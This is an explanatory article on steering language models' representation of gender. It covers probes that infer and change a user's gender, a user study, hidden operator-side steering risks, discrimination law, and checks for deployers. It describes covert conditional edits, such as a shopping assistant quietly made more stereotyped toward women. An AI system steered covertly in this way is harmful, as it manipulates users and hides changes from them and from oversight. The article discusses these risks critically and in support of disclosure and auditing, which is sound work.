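The researchers had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and incomes, and collected thousands of these conversations. To read the user's gender, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and trained a probe on the activation at its last token. The probe was right 94% of the time on new conversations generated the same way. To change the user's gender, they trained a second probe on the last token of the user's own message and added its direction at layers 20 to 29. GPT-4 then compared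 answers to 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and correctly identified which answer was meant for a woman and which for a man in 93% of cases. Steering with the reading probe lowered this to 80%, so the probe that was better at reading gender was again worse at changing it.

Nineteen people then tried a version with a dashboard beside the chat. After six exchanges, the model's inferences about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all exchanges, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had classified him as a woman. Three people received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said she was sad that the settings that produced them "didn't actually match my profile". Another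 asked why the chatbot hadn't suggested hiking once it had identified her as a girl.

This group is small and mostly students and researchers, nobody scored the answers systematically, and the model is old. But later work supports the basic concern. In *It's How You Ask*, a writing style associated with women or men changed a model's replies, while the name at the end of the message did not. Leaving out one's name and pronouns may therefore offer little protection. Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes experiments that use sparse autoencoders to measure how much models infer about an author from a short text, including sex, age and place of origin, but it has no results yet.

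The dashboard showed users the system's guess about their gender and let them change it, and participants strongly wanted both features. An operator could hide both and use the guess to choose advertisements, which several participants worried about. It could also set every user to "male" in the hope of giving everyone the fuller answers, but that would change advice for which a user's gender matters, such as medical advice. Users who are neither women nor men would be worse off under either scheme. Chen and colleagues had planned a non-binary category but dropped it because the artificial conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

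### Turning a stereotype up

A vector that weakens a stereotype usually strengthens it when its sign is reversed. Reversing the sign takes no new research, and the experiments with Llama 2 Chat produced stereotyped text on purpose. Steered text can also remain readable. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test that injected 100 concepts into Steerling-8B, with 20 prompts each, and used another model to grade the output. The score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell by 16%. These figures come from the model's makers, and the article's worked examples do not involve demographic concepts.

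A hidden steering setting in an otherwise respectable product is a greater danger than someone using steering to produce sexist text, since that person could already write it, ask a compliant model for it, or retrain an open one. Suppose a shopping assistant sells more cosmetics when it treats women as more conventionally feminine. Its operator could strengthen the corresponding direction in the model whenever the model infers that the user is a woman, and each recommendation would still look like ordinary personal advice. No such product is known, but the dashboard already has the two components it would need, a probe for the user's gender and a direction that changes the answers.

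### Whose idea of neutral?

Even a well-intentioned operator has to decide how a corrected model should represent gender. In stories about engineers, the model could make half of them women, match the share of women among engineers in the user's country, or leave gender unstated. A midpoint edit builds in one of these choices about gender but presents it as a technical setting.

Users may disagree with the operator's choice. The man who was offered dresses would have preferred the stereotyped answer for his actual gender. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to give users control instead of removing every bias automatically, but they concede that what individuals want may conflict with what is good for society.

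Training also builds developers' views into a model, so imposed values are not a problem specific to steering. Steering differs in what the public has been told about it. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but Forethought argues that these describe the trained model and may not bind what the company adds at runtime. It cites Fable 5, whose hidden limits seemed to contradict Anthropic's commitment that Claude should be open about withholding help. Forethought recommends a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system, and a pledge, which employees could hold their company to, against undisclosed conditional edits. It also warns that once a company can make such edits, governments may press it to make others. For example, a government could demand that a model treat women's traditional roles as the default, and users in that country might never learn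 why the answers had changed.

### When is a correction itself discrimination?

American and European law both restrict using a person's sex to adjust a decision, even when the aim is fairness. Courts have rarely considered activation edits, so what follows applies older rules to them.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of sex. It also forbids selection methods that disadvantage one sex in practice, unless they are job-related and necessary. (An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give cases about such methods low priority, but the statute still stands and applicants can still sue.) Employers can't freely correct such a disadvantage by treating applicants differently by sex. Since 1991 the law has banned adjusting scores, or using different cutoffs, on employment-related tests on the basis of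 sex or race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had passed. The city would have needed a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would make it liable. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court held that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as everyone else. Most current models favour women, so a man could challenge an edit that increased their advantage.

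How an edit works may therefore affect whether it is lawful. An affine edit applies one formula to every applicant and needs no record of anyone's sex, so it looks more like hiding a name than adding points. MiMiC edits only one group, so the system has to classify applicants as women or men and then treat them differently, which is much closer to what the 1991 ban describes. An edit that pushed everyone towards "female" because the model scores women higher would be uniform but hard to defend as neutral. It is unsettled whether a language model's assessment of a resume counts as a "test". Rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly bar lenders from considering sex when they evaluate creditworthiness.

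European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of sex, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one sex at a disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination with a legitimate aim and proportionate means, but direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions. Member states may permit positive action for the underrepresented sex, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Kalanke* (1995) the court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that left room to consider each candidate individually. A steering vector that automatically favours one sex would look more like the Bremen rule. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the court also ended the practice of charging women and men different insurance premiums, although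 insurers had statistics to support the difference.

Inferring a user's gender also raises a data protection issue. In January 2025, the Court of Justice held that the French railway company SNCF doesn't need to know a customer's gender identity to sell a train ticket, so it could not require a title such as "Mr" or "Ms" on that ground. An operator whose chatbot infers gender to tailor its tone would face much the same question.

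The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on admission to education. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it is used in decisions about them. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer who adds a gender edit to a purchased screening tool might well fall under this rule.

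The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so deployers need to check which date is in force. The prohibitions on discrimination apply regardless of the date.

### Is leaving the model alone any safer?

The risks of steering should be compared with those of the alternatives. An unedited model also makes the same mistakes for every user, and nobody outside the company can see why it ranks one applicant above another. Anti-bias instructions in the prompt are unreliable. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, they failed once the prompt described the employer, while the midpoint edit still kept the average gaps small.

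Steering also has practical advantages. An operator can switch it off, change its strength, or run the same request with and without it, none of which is easy after retraining. The operator could also give a regulator the vector, which is a small file, along with the layer and strength used. In a limited comparison on political questions, Anthropic found prompting and feature steering about equally precise.

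These are better reasons to test steering for decisions where gender should play no part than to deploy it, because there may be a simpler fix, such as deleting names. Steering is more useful when details that the employer can't delete, such as membership of an alumni group, reveal gender. It can also be useful in white-box audits, which avoid most of the legal difficulty because they don't change the live system.

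The case for steering gender is much weaker in open-ended conversation. There is no agreed right answer, steering can also change how the system describes a person's profession or status, and the system may misgender someone who has already stated their pronouns.

### What should a deployer check and disclose?

After its tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic concluded that careful evaluation would be necessary before anyone deployed a feature-steered model. General benchmarks are only the beginning of that, although tools for the purpose are appearing, such as the evaluation suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model* (2026). A deployer who wants to steer gender in a consequential system could reasonably run these checks:

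1. Compare the edited model with the unedited one, with a good instruction, with a version that deletes names and pronouns, and with a random vector of the same length. If deletion works as well, there is little reason to steer.
2. Use the real prompt, with the employer's or lender's own text in it, at the strength and layers that will go live. SteerViT's reversal between weak and full strength shows why results from other settings aren't enough.
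3. Count individual decisions that change when only the person's gender does, as well as the average gap. Record the overall acceptance rate too, since an edit can make a model far more lenient towards everyone.
4. Where outcomes are known, measure how often qualified women and qualified men succeed.
5. Test factual gender beside stereotypes, as Veloso and Schütze urge. Include people who use "they" and passages that mention several people.
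6. Look at race and age within each gender. The worst result for SteerViT appeared only when the researchers compared Black women with other women.
7. Repeat everything when the model changes. A vector fits the activations of one particular model, and an update can leave it pointing somewhere else.

For each decision, the system should log whether the vector was active, its version and its strength, so that someone can later rerun a disputed case without the vector. An oversight officer under the AI Act would also need this record.

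Operators should disclose gender steering where the people affected will see it, not deep in technical documentation. An applicant or user should be able to find out that the system edits its representation of gender, whether that means their own gender or that of people in the text, why the operator does this, and whether the edit applies to everyone or only under certain conditions. If a chatbot uses a guess about the user's gender, it should show the guess and let the user correct it or stop the chatbot from using it. The operator should publish test results by group, including failures, and give independent auditors access to the model both with and without the edit. With only the edited version, auditors can find a gap between groups but can't tell whether the edit caused it.
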